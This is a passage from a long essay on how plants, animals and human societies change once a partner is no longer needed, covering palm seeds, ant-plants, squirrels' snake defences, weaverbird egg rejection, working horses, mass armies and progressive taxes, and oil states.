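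Selection on seed size reversed in these forests. While toucans were present, they could carry large seeds, which generally give seedlings a better start. Once only small birds remained, a large seed was likely to fall beneath its parent, so large size became a handicap. The palms already varied in seed size, with some seeds just narrow enough for a thrush to swallow and others just too wide, so a palm with slightly smaller seeds benefited immediately.

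Unlike the Madagascar research, this study covers a single species, so the loss of other species cannot explain the smaller seeds. But it compares different forests today and does not follow one forest through time, so dry or poor ground could also explain the difference. Carvalho, Galetti and colleagues (2016), in *Defaunation leads to microevolutionary changes in a tropical palm*, found genetic differences that fit the evolutionary explanation. The loss of large fruit-eaters was the main factor behind differences in the frequency of gene variants between populations, and palms in forests without these animals were 1.5 times more alike genetically. This shows that the populations had changed genetically, but not that the genes behind seed size had changed. *Frugivore richness poorly predicts seed dispersal effectiveness under climate change* (2026) says only that the shift to thrushes and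 tanagers "may even have driven" the reduction in seed size.

A palm's seeds can shrink within a century, yet the big American fruits have lasted for 10,000 years. The sizes of the remaining animals may partly explain the difference. When a seed narrows from 13 millimetres to 11, it becomes small enough for a thrush to carry. But a fruit that shrinks from 10 centimetres to 9 is still far too big for any living bird in the forest to swallow, so the tree gains no new carrier and benefits only from making less pulp. An agouti can carry the fruit in its teeth at either size.

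### Oil glands and ant food

For the remaining plants, nobody knows when the partnership ended, so no one can calculate how quickly they changed. They still show which parts plants lost afterward and which they kept.

Most species of *Ceratandra*, a genus of South African orchids, secrete oil that certain bees collect. In 1998 the botanist Kim Steiner described how one species, *Ceratandra grandiflora*, had switched from these bees to beetles. Its oil glands have shrunk. Beetles do not collect the oil, so selection for producing it weakened. But beetles may also have favoured flowers of a different shape, so some of the shrinkage could be due to the new partner.

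In another family, Malpighiaceae, oil flowers pollinated by oil bees have kept their glands in the same position for tens of millions of years. Nine lineages that lost their oil bees went on to change their flowers considerably. Davis, Schaefer and colleagues (2014), in *Long-term morphological stasis maintained by a plant-pollinator mutualism*, therefore conclude that the bees' preferences, rather than any difficulty in growing a different flower, had kept the flowers the same.

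*Cecropia* trees, which grow in tropical America, depend on ants to attack leaf-eating insects and vines. *The Effect of Symbiotic Ant Colonies on Plant Growth* reports that most species house the ants in their hollow stems and feed them Müllerian bodies, small packets rich in the carbohydrate glycogen, produced by pads called trichilia at the base of each leaf stalk. About 80 percent of *Cecropia* species are ant-plants, according to *Cecropia and its biotic defenses*, and most of the others grow at higher elevations or on islands where their ants are missing. A family tree of the genus, published in 2017 by Juanita Gutiérrez-Valencia, Guillaume Chomicki and Susanne Renner, indicates eight separate losses of the partnership with ants, mostly at high altitude and on Caribbean islands.

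Janzen, who later proposed that some fruits evolved to be eaten by mammals that are now extinct, described the island trees in 1973. Their stems are still hollow, but many of the trees no longer make Müllerian bodies. In 1977 the botanist Fred Rickson compared *Cecropia peltata* on several Caribbean islands and found a gradual loss, with some trees still producing these food bodies and others producing few or none.

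This looks like relaxed selection acting on parts that differ in their uses and in the resources needed to make them. Müllerian bodies take carbohydrate to make and feed ants. A hollow stem probably takes less material than a solid one, which may help a fast-growing tree gain height. The comparison may slightly overstate how quickly the food bodies disappear, however, because *Cecropia and its biotic defenses* counts a species as an ant-plant if it makes Müllerian bodies in at least part of its range. A species that had lost its ants but still made food for them would therefore not count as a loss.

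### Twelve plants that gave up their ants

The Hydnophytinae, a group of about 105 species in South-East Asia, Australasia and the Pacific, grow on tree branches and have no roots in the soil. Each plant has a swollen stem full of chambers where ants nest, and the ants' waste supplies it with nutrients. Some species accept almost any ant that lives in trees, while others specialise in one or two species. The size of the entrance holes determines which animals can get in.

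Chomicki and Renner (2017), in *Partner abundance controls mutualism stability and the pace of morphological change*, worked out how often these partnerships had ended. They used DNA to build a family tree and classified each living species as a specialist, a generalist or a plant without ants. They then used a statistical model to estimate which of these each ancestor most likely was. If one species without ants sits among generalist relatives, for example, the simplest explanation is that its own line lost the partnership.

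They found 12 losses. An earlier version of the analysis, Chomicki (2016), *Ant/Plant Symbioses*, covered 76 species and found ten, so the exact number depends on the data and the model. The losses occurred at high altitude, where ants are scarce. *Network reorganization and breakdown of an ant–plant protection mutualism with elevation* (Plowman, Hood and colleagues, 2017) reported a similar decline in Papua New Guinea, where ant-plants became rarer higher up and the average plant had fewer kinds of ant to partner with.

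All 12 losses began with generalists. How surprising this is depends on how common generalists were. If losses occurred at random and generalists made up three-quarters of the group's history, the chance of all 12 beginning with generalists would be about 3 percent. If generalists made up nine-tenths, the chance would be 28 percent. The review *The evolution of mutualistic dependence* finds a similar pattern in other mutualisms, where species that depend less on their partners return to independence more often.

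Some specialists may also have lost their ants and died out, leaving no descendants. In Fiji, Chomicki found that birds spread the seeds of the generalist species, but the specialists rely on a single ant, *Philidris nagasau*, which plants their seeds in tree bark and fertilises the seedlings by defecating in their tiny chambers. A specialist that lost this ant would lose both its seed carrier and its fertiliser, and would probably die out. The 12 losses therefore include only plants that survived without their ants.

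The entrance holes of specialist plants have hardly changed size over millions of years, but hole size evolves much faster in lineages that have lost their ants. Chomicki and Renner infer that selection removes specialists whose holes are too large or too small for their partner, and that this selection stops once the ants are gone. The model measures how quickly hole size changes in either direction, so a high rate does not mean that the holes are closing up. The plants also still have their chambers. *Climate and symbioses with ants modulate leaf/stem scaling in epiphytes* reports that the chambers form whether or not ants are present, and that in species without ants, other invertebrates and even tree frogs now live in them.

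Relaxed selection may not fully explain the change. If some of these new tenants benefit the plant, selection may favour holes that let them in. In *Mutualisms drive plant trait evolution beyond interaction-related traits*, Burin, Campbell and colleagues (2024) list both relaxed selection by the old partner and selection by a new one as explanations for the faster change that follows the end of a partnership. In their analysis of 89 species, specialised partnerships were associated with slower change even in traits that play no part in housing ants, such as leaf size, so some of the difference in entrance holes may reflect a general difference in how fast these plants evolve.

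### What the fast cases have in common

| Plant and what it lost | Time | Generations | Change | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeyflower, pollinators | About 15 months of growing time | 10 | Gap between anther and stigma 26% narrower | New: plants had to set seed alone |
| Monkeyflower, any use for self-fertilisation | About 15 months of growing time | 10 | Seeds from an untouched flower down by half | Unclear, possibly a side effect |
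| Field pansy, many of its bees | 20 to 29 years | At most 29 | Nectar down 20%, flowers 10% smaller | Both new and relaxed |
| Jussara palm, large birds | About a century | 4 to 6 | Seeds over 12 mm largely gone | New: small birds cannot swallow large seeds |
| *Cecropia*, ants | Unknown | Unknown | Ant food reduced or lost, hollow stems kept | Mostly relaxed |
| *Ceratandra grandiflora*, oil bees | Unknown | Unknown | Smaller oil glands | Relaxed, perhaps with selection by beetles |
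| Hydnophytinae, ants | Within several million years | Unknown | Entrance holes change faster, chambers kept | Relaxed, perhaps with selection by new tenants |

In the fast cases, plants already differed in the trait, and a small change immediately improved their reproduction. Plants with a slightly narrower gap set more seed, and another bird could carry a slightly smaller palm seed. Monkeyflower petals also varied, but smaller petals do not seem to have helped a plant set seed, and the petals did not shrink in the first experiment. In the second, selection for fast development led to smaller flowers, but in the populations that still reproduced only with pollen from other plants. Whether a new pressure acts on a trait therefore seems to matter more than whether the trait has lost its use.

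The fast and slow rates are hard to compare. The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich pointed out in 1983 that evolution appears slower when measured over longer periods, because long periods include standstills and reversals. If an entrance hole doubled in width within 1,000 years and then stayed the same for a million, the average rate would be tiny. The fast cases also come from populations that survived. In the second generation, monkeyflowers without bees produced about 4 percent as much seed as those with bees, and a wild population might have died out before it adapted.

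The pansies' rate of change allows a rough estimate for the giant fruits. If pulp shrank by 0.9 percent per generation, as pansy nectar did, a tree with one generation per century would lose about 60 percent of it in 10,000 years. The fruits may have kept their pulp because it burdens a tree less than nectar burdens a pansy, or because it still attracts enough carriers to be worth making. Some of the fruits may also have shrunk. Botanists could measure the change in pansies by growing seed collected before the bees declined, but nobody has a fruit from before the gomphotheres died out to compare with today's.

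## Why some useless traits last for hundreds of thousands of years

Nectar in the Paris pansies fell by a fifth in about 25 generations. Some California ground squirrels still treat snakes as dangerous, even though their ancestors had lived without snakes for an estimated 70,000 to 300,000 years.

The best-documented cases of such persistence are defences against enemies. Biologists can usually tell whether a predator lives in a place and can often estimate when its prey moved somewhere without it. There seems to be no equally well-dated case of a plant or animal that kept serving a vanished partner for so long, so any lesson for fruit trees has to be inferred from defences against animals such as snakes and cuckoos.

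### Squirrels that still recognise snakes

California ground squirrels (*Spermophilus beecheyi*) share much of their range with rattlesnakes and gopher snakes, which eat squirrel pups. The squirrels' blood binds rattlesnake venom, which gives them some resistance to a bite. They also harass snakes by staring at them, waving their tails and throwing sand with their front paws.

Coss and Biardi (1997), in *Individual variation in the antisnake behavior of California ground squirrels (Spermophilus beecheyi)*, tested 80 wild adults from ten sites in California and Oregon. Snakes were common at five of the sites and rare or absent at the other five. Each squirrel spent five minutes with a caged rattlesnake and five minutes with a caged gopher snake, five days apart and in either order. Every squirrel treated both snakes as dangerous, raising the hair on its tail, stretching out its body and becoming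 jumpy. Squirrels from sites with few or no snakes threw sand and waved their tails about as often as those from sites where snakes were common.

The behaviour had changed in less obvious ways. Squirrels from sites with few or no snakes were more agitated, yet spent more time within striking range of the gopher snake. In squirrels from snake-rich sites, watching, signalling and throwing sand varied together in ways that looked like tactics and were unrelated to how agitated the squirrel was. In the other group, these tactics seemed to have broken up into separate actions.

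Venom resistance declined much more. Smith, Coss and colleagues (1993) found in *Development of Antisnake Defenses in California Ground Squirrels (Spermophilus Beecheyi)* that resistance had fallen by about 59 percent in a population that had lived with almost no rattlesnakes for an estimated 9,000 years. At a steady rate, resistance would halve about every 7,000 years, leaving roughly 0.1 percent after 70,000. This fits the nearly complete loss that Lahti and colleagues report in squirrels near Lake Tahoe, which have lived without snakes for about that long. The match is rough because the two populations belong to different subspecies and the dates are estimates.

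The wild adults might have learned to fear snakes, but Smith and colleagues also tested pups born in the laboratory. Pups from the population with few rattlesnakes were more cautious with a rattlesnake than with a gopher snake. A more serious objection is that some places without rattlesnakes still have gopher snakes, so recognising a snake is still useful there. Blumstein and colleagues (2006) also point out that even a rare predator may significantly affect its prey's behaviour. The Lake Tahoe squirrels are therefore better evidence than those from sites where snakes are merely scarce.

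Arctic ground squirrels (*Spermophilus parryii*) have lived without snakes for about 3 million years and have lost both defences. In *Evolutionary Dissipation of an Antisnake System* (1990), Goldthwaite, Coss and Owings compared them with California squirrels that had never met a snake. They exposed each animal to a gopher snake and, separately, a rat. In a burrow, the California squirrels harassed the snake more than twice as much as they harassed the rat, while the Arctic squirrels did not distinguish between the two. Above ground, the Arctic squirrels went closer to the snake than the California squirrels did, and the snake struck them more often.

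The Arctic squirrels kept the throwing movement. Coss and Biardi describe some that threw nothing at a rattlesnake but vigorously pelted a domestic cat, which looks a little like the lynx that hunts them. Squirrels also use the movement to dig burrows and clear debris, so it remained useful when recognising snakes did not. Nobody knows when in those 3 million years the squirrels lost the ability to recognise snakes.

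### Weaverbirds that still check their eggs

The diederik cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of the village weaver (*Ploceus cucullatus*), an African bird. The cuckoo's eggs resemble weaver eggs, but each female weaver lays eggs of one consistent colour and pattern that differs from her neighbours', so she can spot a foreign egg and throw it out. People took weavers to the Caribbean island of Hispaniola more than 200 years ago and to Mauritius in 1886. Neither island has the cuckoo. Over roughly 100 generations on Hispaniola and 60 on Mauritius, the eggs within a clutch became more varied and the eggs of different females became more alike.

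Lahti (2006), in *Persistence of Egg Recognition in the Absence of Cuckoo Brood Parasitism*, tested whether the birds had also lost the habit of rejecting foreign eggs by swapping eggs in nearly 400 nests on the two islands and in Africa. He found no significant difference between island and African weavers when the foreign eggs differed equally from the hosts' own. When the foreign egg was an ordinary one from the same population that differed in spotting from the host's, weavers in The Gambia rejected 55 percent and those on Hispaniola only 15 percent, but foreign eggs are harder to tell apart on Hispaniola. To compare responses to equally different eggs, Lahti also painted some of the Hispaniola eggs in colours common in Africa and took South African eggs to Mauritius.

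The result explains why two earlier studies disagreed. In 1989 Cruz and Wiley reported that Hispaniola's weavers rarely rejected eggs. Ten years later Robert and Sorci found them rejecting two-thirds of the eggs that looked different, and inferred that the defence had quickly returned because another parasitic bird, the shiny cowbird, had reached the island. When Lahti imitated both methods on the same population, the birds rejected 15 percent of the eggs with the first method and 64 percent with the second. The two teams had used different ranges of egg colours, so the birds' ability had probably not changed.

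So a habit can survive after losing much of its effect. If the diederik cuckoo reached Hispaniola, the weavers would inspect their eggs as carefully as their ancestors did but would raise more cuckoos than their ancestors did. An observer who saw the birds inspecting their eggs would learn little about how well the habit protects them.

Weavers sometimes lay in each other's nests, so the habit might still have a use. Lahti doubts that this explains its survival, because the same threat should also have preserved the distinctive eggs. In *Population Differentiation and Rapid Evolution of Egg Color*, Lahti (2008) found that eggs on both islands had become a more intense blue-green, so the change in the eggs may not be pure decay. The new color may be an adaptation to strong sunlight once cuckoos no longer mattered.

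The leiothrix, an Asian songbird that people brought to Hawaii between 1911 and 1937, shows a similar pattern. Its eggs there now vary less from nest to nest, but it still rejects foreign eggs, according to *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes*.

### Whether behaviour outlasts the body

Guppies, small freshwater fish, swim in schools to defend against predators. Researchers in Trinidad moved some from a stream with many predators to one with few. After 16 years, or about 50 generations, the males had become more colourful and the fish reproduced differently, but they schooled as before. Schooling makes it harder for a fish to defend a patch of food, so it should have been a disadvantage in the safer stream. In another population, defensive behaviour had declined after about 100 generations. The guppies may therefore show only a delay of a few decades, which is far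 weaker evidence of persistence than the squirrels provide.

Rayner and colleagues, who review these cases, call a behaviour vestigial if it once raised fitness and no longer does, whether or not it has become rarer. They report that behaviour often outlasts the bodily traits that went with it.

| Animal | Behaviour that remained | Bodily trait that shrank or disappeared | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
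| Threespine stickleback in lakes | Responses to predators | Bony armour | Up to 20,000 years |
| Atlantic molly in a dark cave | Choosing mates by sight, when tested in light | Eyes, which are smaller but still work | Up to 10,000 years |
| Hawaiian field cricket | Wing movements of singing | Structures that make the sound | At least 50 generations |
| Santa Catalina rattlesnake | Shaking the tail at a threat | Rattle | Unknown |

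The crickets are the most surprising of these, because moving the wings takes energy and produces no song in a silent male. Several island populations of rattlesnakes in the Gulf of California, off Mexico, largely lack working rattles, and *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* reports that island snakes without rattles still shake their tails. Rayner and colleagues found no measurements of whether the Santa Catalina snakes do this less often than their relatives.

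Losing a body part can help preserve the behaviour that used it. Once a cricket's wings are silent, moving them no longer attracts parasitic flies, so selection against the movement weakens. Behaviour also varies with experience and circumstances, so inherited differences account for less of the variation and selection has less effect.

As of 2022, nobody had tested the pattern quantitatively, and the examples may be a biased sample, because biologists are more likely to notice a snake shaking a missing rattle than a behaviour that has disappeared. The pattern also has clear exceptions. Researchers hatched water fleas from eggs buried in pond mud. Of ten lines from a period with many fish, six changed how they moved in response to light when they smelled fish. Only one of ten lines did so from about a decade later, when fish were scarce. Rayner and colleagues also cite an endangered species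 that lost its defensive behaviour within 13 generations on an island without predators. A fair test would need species chosen because they had lost an enemy, regardless of which traits they had kept.

### What can hold a trait in place

The simplest explanation for a trait that seems useless is that it still has another use. Wallabies and kangaroos provide some of the best evidence. *Overcoming the phantoms of the past* reports that species that lost all their predators apparently soon lost their defensive behaviour, while those that lost only one or two mostly kept it. One remaining predator can be enough to preserve wariness towards the ones that are gone.

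Buttressing pleiotropy can preserve a trait that no longer has any use. Pleiotropy is the effect of one gene on several traits. If the genes that build a useless trait also build a useful one, selection preserves both, because most mutations that damage the first also damage the second. In crustaceans, for example, the same nerve cells control chewing and swallowing, so a mutation that removed one way of chewing would probably interfere with swallowing. Similar nerve circuits drive a cricket's singing movements, which may be why silent males still make them. Coss and Biardi suggest that squirrels recognise snakes with parts of the visual system that they also need for other things.

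Lahti and colleagues conceded in 2009 that nobody had shown this effect directly in a natural population. They proposed checking whether selection still removes mutations from the genes behind an apparently useless trait. In dodder (*Cuscuta*), a plant that takes its food from other plants, selection seems to protect genes for photosynthesis. But a hidden use of the trait would produce the same result as buttressing. Rayner and colleagues found in 2022 that detailed genetic studies of vestigial behaviours were still missing.

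A behaviour may also last because an animal performs it only when something triggers it. A squirrel that never meets a snake spends no energy on throwing sand at one, so selection cannot favour squirrels that would throw less. By contrast, the body produces venom resistance and egg colour whether or not an enemy is near. Lahti's experiment gives this explanation some support. In 43 of 45 nests where he had only handled and marked the weavers' own eggs, the birds threw none out. Egg rejection is therefore nearly inactive in an ordinary nest, though the bird still has to maintain the nerves behind it. A triggered response can nevertheless disappear quickly, as it did in the water fleas.

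This protection depends on the trigger being absent. A partner that is still present triggers the service each time it turns up, which leaves the provider worse off, so selection can act against the habit. The squirrels kept a defence that went unused because the enemy had vanished, so they are a poor guide to how long a provider would go on serving a partner that was no longer useful but was still present.

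Later mutations can also reduce the harm a trait does to its carrier, as apparently happened with insecticide resistance in potato beetles. Lahti and colleagues raise the possibility that resistance to the drug chloroquine has become so much less harmful to some malaria parasites that it continues after people stop using the drug.

Gene flow can restore a trait from places where it is still useful. Baltic clams burrow to escape crabs, and clams from an area that has had no such crabs for several thousand years burrow just as readily. Edelaar, Piersma and Postma considered whether this was due to gene flow or because burrowing does the clams little harm. Gene flow cannot explain the island weavers, which live an ocean away from the African ones. It also does not fully explain the squirrels, because migrants from snake country would have brought genes for venom resistance along with those for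 recognising snakes.

Finally, a useless trait may last because the population has no inherited variation in it, so selection cannot remove it. Père David's deer still groomed as if to remove ticks after some 800 years in captivity with few or no ticks, but all living members of the species descend from 18 animals and may have little inherited variation in grooming. Lahti and colleagues wrote in 2009 that there was no definitive evidence from nature that a useless trait had lasted because it did little harm, because of gene flow or because variation was missing.

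### How a costly trait comes loose

Buttressing protects a useless trait only while it remains tied to the useful one. If the useless trait lowers fitness, selection favours any mutation that removes it and leaves the useful trait intact. In some wild fruit flies, for example, only two to seven changes in the DNA that controls a single gene were enough to remove a spot from the wing. Such changes can switch a gene off in one part of the body while it keeps working elsewhere.

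The bushcricket that reproduces without mating can still hear, but it seems to have largely lost its response to male song, even though hearing and responding both depend on the ear. The females show little or no tendency to move towards the song of males of a closely related species.

The time a separation takes depends on how often the right mutation arises and how much it increases fitness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mutation arises in one in a million births and the population has 10,000 births per generation. It then appears about once every 100 generations and is usually lost by chance. If its fitness advantage is small, its probability of spreading is roughly twice that advantage.

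| Cost of the useless trait | Chance that one such mutation spreads | Average wait for one that does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 50,000 generations |
| 1% | 2% | 5,000 generations |
| 10% | About 20% | 500 generations |

The wait would be a tenth as long in a population ten times larger. If no single mutation can separate the two traits, the useless one may last as long as the useful one.

The big American fruits have less of this protection than a squirrel's fear of snakes does. A tree makes pulp every fruiting season, whether or not an animal comes. Large seeds may still help seedlings on poor soil, and selection for them could keep the fruit from becoming small, since a fruit has to be at least as big as its seed. But a mutation that thinned the pulp without shrinking the seed would save the tree sugar without harming the seedling.

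## What became of horses, soldiers and taxpayers when they were needed less

A tree keeps making fruit pulp until mutation and selection change it, but farmers and governments can see that they need a partner less and cut what they provide within a few years. Their responses have varied. American farmers stopped breeding most of their working horses. Countries that no longer needed mass armies let heavy taxes on the rich lapse, but kept votes for everyone and expanded their welfare states. Several governments with oil money spend heavily on citizens whose taxes they do not need, but allow them little say in government.

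### Working horses

The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by 88 percent between 1915 and 1960, from about 26.5 million to 3.1 million, according to Kilby (2007) in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*. It took until the early 1940s to halve and then fell faster. In *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, Csorba (1959) reported drops of 44 percent between 1920 and 1940, 46 percent in the 1940s, and more than 57 percent between 1950 and 1958, or about 3, 6 and 10 percent a year.

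A horse can live for 25 years or more, so farmers could reduce the number of horses by 3 percent a year largely by breeding fewer foals. Later they also sold many horses for slaughter. In 1940, the number that federally inspected plants turned into animal food equalled 6 percent of that year's net fall in the farm horse population. From 1948 to 1958 the figure averaged about 40 percent, and most of the meat went to dogs and cats.

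Cars and trucks replaced horses on the roads and tractors replaced them in the fields, but it is hard to say how much each contributed to the fall in horse numbers. Tractors alone can't have caused the early decline. Ford's first tractor dates from 1917, according to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*, and in 1940 there was still only one tractor for every four farms. But tractors worked faster, and a 1943 study in the South found that using one instead of mules cut operating expenses per acre by up to half on some jobs. Csorba also points to the merging of small farms into larger ones, which jobs outside farming had accelerated.

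Horses and mules persisted most in the South, on small farms that grew cotton or tobacco and could not afford a tractor. Two-thirds of the American farms that still used work animals in 1956 used them on fewer than ten days that year. About three-quarters of these farms had no tractor, so they may have kept a mule because a few days of ploughing justified its feed, rather than out of habit.

The later recovery came from recreation and sport. The American Horse Council, which lobbies for the industry, estimated the population at 9.2 million horses in 2003, a third more than ten years earlier. US Equestrian's *Most comprehensive horse study ever* divides these into 3.9 million for recreation, 2.7 million for showing, 0.8 million for racing and the rest for other uses. The population has since shrunk again, from 7.2 million in 2017 to 6.6 million in 2023, according to American Horse Publications'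 *Results from the 2023 National Equine Economic Impact Study Released*. The United States had roughly one horse or mule for every four people in 1915 and now has about one horse for every 50.

These counts are not strictly comparable. USDA's *2022 Census of Agriculture* found 2.4 million horses and ponies, but it covers only farms and misses many animals kept for pleasure. The count at the low point, which Kilby places in the 1950s and Kentucky Equine Research in the 1970s, has the same gap. So the fall to 3.1 million is probably exaggerated, though most working horses certainly disappeared.

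Recreation was a new use for horses, and it favoured different animals. Breeders registered about 2,000 Thoroughbred foals a year in the 1920s and more than 50,000 by the late 1980s, according to the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024), while donkeys and mules declined. The recovery came too late for the animals that were no longer needed for work. In 1952 alone, slaughterhouses turned more than 357,000 horses and mules into animal food.

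### If horses could vote

In a 1983 chapter that the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints, the economist Wassily Leontief argued that machines would reduce the role of human labour as tractors had reduced the role of horses. Lower wages could delay this, just as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the switch to tractors. But the delay would be temporary, because machines keep improving and wages can fall only so far.

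Leontief also joked that if horses had been able to vote and join a political party, Congress could have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture, perhaps by declaring it necessary for national defence and hiding the cost in the military budget. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) wrote that people differ from horses because they can reason and, in a democracy, vote. He expected them to use their votes to get shorter working hours and more income support.

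According to *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016), most economists still rejected the comparison between workers and horses, usually because earlier machines had created new work for people as well as taking over old work. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, quoted in DeLong's *Must-Read* (2015), also object that people can own capital, so they can have an income even if nobody wants their labour. They concede that a small share of people own most of the capital, which makes this poor protection for everyone else.

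Something like Leontief's pasture did come about on a small scale. Until the 1960s, people could round up wild horses on public land and sell them for pet food. In 1971, after a letter-writing campaign that included many schoolchildren, Congress passed a law to protect the horses. The government now removes surplus animals from the range and offers them for adoption, and for about three decades it kept unadopted animals until they died. According to Kilby, it spent $20.1 million in 2005 on about 27,000 horses and burros in its holding facilities, or roughly $750 each.

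These horses did no work for the government, but they had supporters who could vote. This protected them less than having their own votes would have. In December 2004 Congress allowed the government to sell unwanted horses without restrictions, to save the cost of lifetime care.

### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

For about a century, powerful states needed a large share of their young men as soldiers. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012), a study of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000, concluded that railways were the main reason. Trains could supply an army of millions, which would have starved if it had to find its food along the way. The average wartime army of a great power was nearly six times as large in the twentieth century as in the nineteenth.

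From about 1970, precision weapons such as cruise missiles allowed states to strike from a distance with far fewer soldiers. The evidence that missiles caused armies to shrink is weaker than the evidence about railways, because countries may have bought missiles and cut their armies for the same reason.

Scheve and Stasavage, in *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, link mass armies to heavy taxes on the rich. They collected the top rates of income and inheritance tax in 20 countries, mainly in Western Europe and North America, from 1800 to 2013. These rates were low before the First World War. During and just after the war, countries that had mobilised on a large scale adopted top income tax rates above 70 percent, according to *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs* in Stanford News. Some rates passed 90 percent in the Second World War.

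Their explanation is fairness. Governments conscripted labour but not capital, and many owners of capital profited from wartime orders. People who would normally have preferred one tax rate for everyone could therefore accept that the rich should pay a higher one. Britain's Labour Party called for a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of men.

Another possible explanation is that poorer people voted for these taxes once they had the vote. Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, tested this by comparing changes in inheritance tax rates in countries that extended the vote, or mobilised for war, with changes over the same years in countries that did not. They found very strong evidence that mobilisation affected rates and little evidence that extending the vote did. But the vote seems to have mattered in combination with mobilisation, since democracies that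 mobilised raised taxes on the rich much more than non-democracies did.

The countries in the worst financial trouble during wartime were not the ones that taxed the rich most, which suggests that need for money alone does not explain these taxes. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* finds that mobilisation led to much smaller tax rises on the rich in countries whose factories and buildings were badly damaged, because those countries wanted to leave capital for rebuilding.

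*War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020) describes the same period as a conflict between classes. Poor people wanted the rich to pay in exchange for conscription, while the rich, who expected to lose wealth in the war, wanted lower taxes. In its data from up to 18 countries, mass warfare led to heavier taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. If this is right, people who contributed a great deal could still be denied a reward by those with power.

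All these studies compare whole countries, and Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, objects that such comparisons cannot isolate why taxes rose. The effect of a feeling that soldiers deserved compensation is hard to separate from the effects of everything else a world war changes.

### What the end of the mass army took away

High taxes on the rich lasted for decades after the wars. Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015) quotes the economist Juliana Londoño Vélez, who found that the effect of mass mobilisation on taxes did not vanish when the fighting ended. In the United States, the top income tax rate was 94 percent in 1944 and still 91 percent in the early 1960s. It then fell to 70 percent in 1965, 50 percent in 1982 and 28 percent in 1988, before rising to between 30 and 40 percent.

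Scheve and Stasavage argue that the decline in taxes on the rich was inevitable. Once memories of wartime sacrifice faded, supporters of high taxes could argue only that the rich were able to pay, which had never persuaded enough people. Scheve and Stasavage acknowledge that their theory does not explain when the taxes fell. In the United States, the first big cut came while the government was still drafting men, and the deepest came some years after the draft ended in 1973. The long delay suggests that wartime rates had become a habit that somebody had to overturn, but other causes may have emerged in the meantime, such as owners of capital finding it easier to move their money abroad.

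Campaign donations and lobbying are another possible cause, but they do not explain what happened in every country. Canada abolished its inheritance tax in 1971 and Sweden in 2004, although private money plays a much smaller part in Swedish politics than in American.

Voting rights, by contrast, outlasted conscription. Several countries extended the vote during or just after the First World War. In 1918 Britain gave it to nearly all men over 21, to many women over 30, and to men as young as 19 who had served in the war. Britain's last conscripts left the forces in 1963, and nobody proposed taking the vote from the men who came after them. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. The draft ended two years later, and the voting age stayed at 18.

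Military service was never the only reason for giving people the vote, though. New Zealand gave it to women in 1893 and Finland in 1906, without a mass war and without expecting women to fight. A right that many people hold for several reasons can survive when one of those reasons disappears, much as a bushcricket that no longer listens for a mate may keep its hearing because it helps the insect avoid bats.

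Most of the growth of welfare states came after the age of the mass army had peaked. Government revenue in the 20 countries rose from 9 percent of national income in 1900 to 20 percent in 1950 and 43 percent by the end of the century, and pensions and health care take up a large part of that money. Onorato and colleagues note that many scholars regard mass warfare as critical to the rise of welfare states, and veterans' benefits were certainly a large part of public spending after 1945. But Sweden built one of the most generous welfare states after staying out of both world wars. War may have sped up the growth of the welfare state, but other things were evidently enough to sustain it, including the millions of voters who expected a pension.

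The top rate of tax fell but pensions did not, partly because ordinary voters see no loss from a lower top rate, at least at first. A pension cut reduces the income of people who vote in large numbers.

The former conscripts also continued to work, pay taxes, and staff the offices and police forces that governments depend on. They had lost only one of their uses, so the end of the mass army can't show what would have happened if they had lost all of them.

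### States that live on oil

Governments with enough oil need their citizens less, at least as taxpayers. Kuwait and Qatar, for example, do not tax wages. If rulers elsewhere had to grant parliaments and elections in exchange for taxes, rulers with oil may never have to make that bargain.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea using data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Richer countries tend to be more democratic, but countries that exported more oil relative to the size of their economies were less so. Ross found at least limited support for three explanations. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and spending high, which gives people less reason to demand a say. It can also pay for stronger security forces. And growth based on oil may not bring the education and new kinds of work that help people organise.

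In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the claim that oil wealth makes countries less democratic. They argued that comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark reveals little about oil's effect, because the two differed in many ways before anyone drilled a well. They instead followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and tested whether each became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals rose. They found no general tendency for this to happen, and some tests suggested that resources had slightly helped democracy.

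In 2014 Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that oil should have had little political effect before the 1970s, because foreign companies kept most of the profit until governments took over the industry. They reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil had hindered democracy in the later period. Their reply is reasonable, but it limits the claim to a few decades, and the evidence from those decades depends heavily on a small number of countries.

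Latin America does not fit the original claim either. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries were more democratic, on average, than their neighbours. His explanation is that elites in very unequal countries fear democracy because poor voters may tax them, and oil money makes such taxes less necessary. Venezuela, which held competitive elections from 1958, was long the best example, but it later became authoritarian despite its oil.

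Hundreds of studies had examined the politics of resource wealth by the time Ross reviewed the field in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015). Ross concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, which is different from saying that it destroys democracies. Most citizens of the Gulf monarchies had never had a vote that could remove a government, so they did not lose one when their rulers stopped needing taxes.

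They do receive a great deal, including free health care, cheap fuel and well-paid government jobs. When protests spread through the Arab world in early 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of new spending on housing, wages and benefits. Its rulers needed their citizens to stay calm, even though they did not need more tax or work from them at that moment.

Foreign workers make up nearly nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, but they get few of the benefits that citizens enjoy, and the government can deport them if they protest. What people receive in these countries depends much more on citizenship than on contribution.

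### Norway

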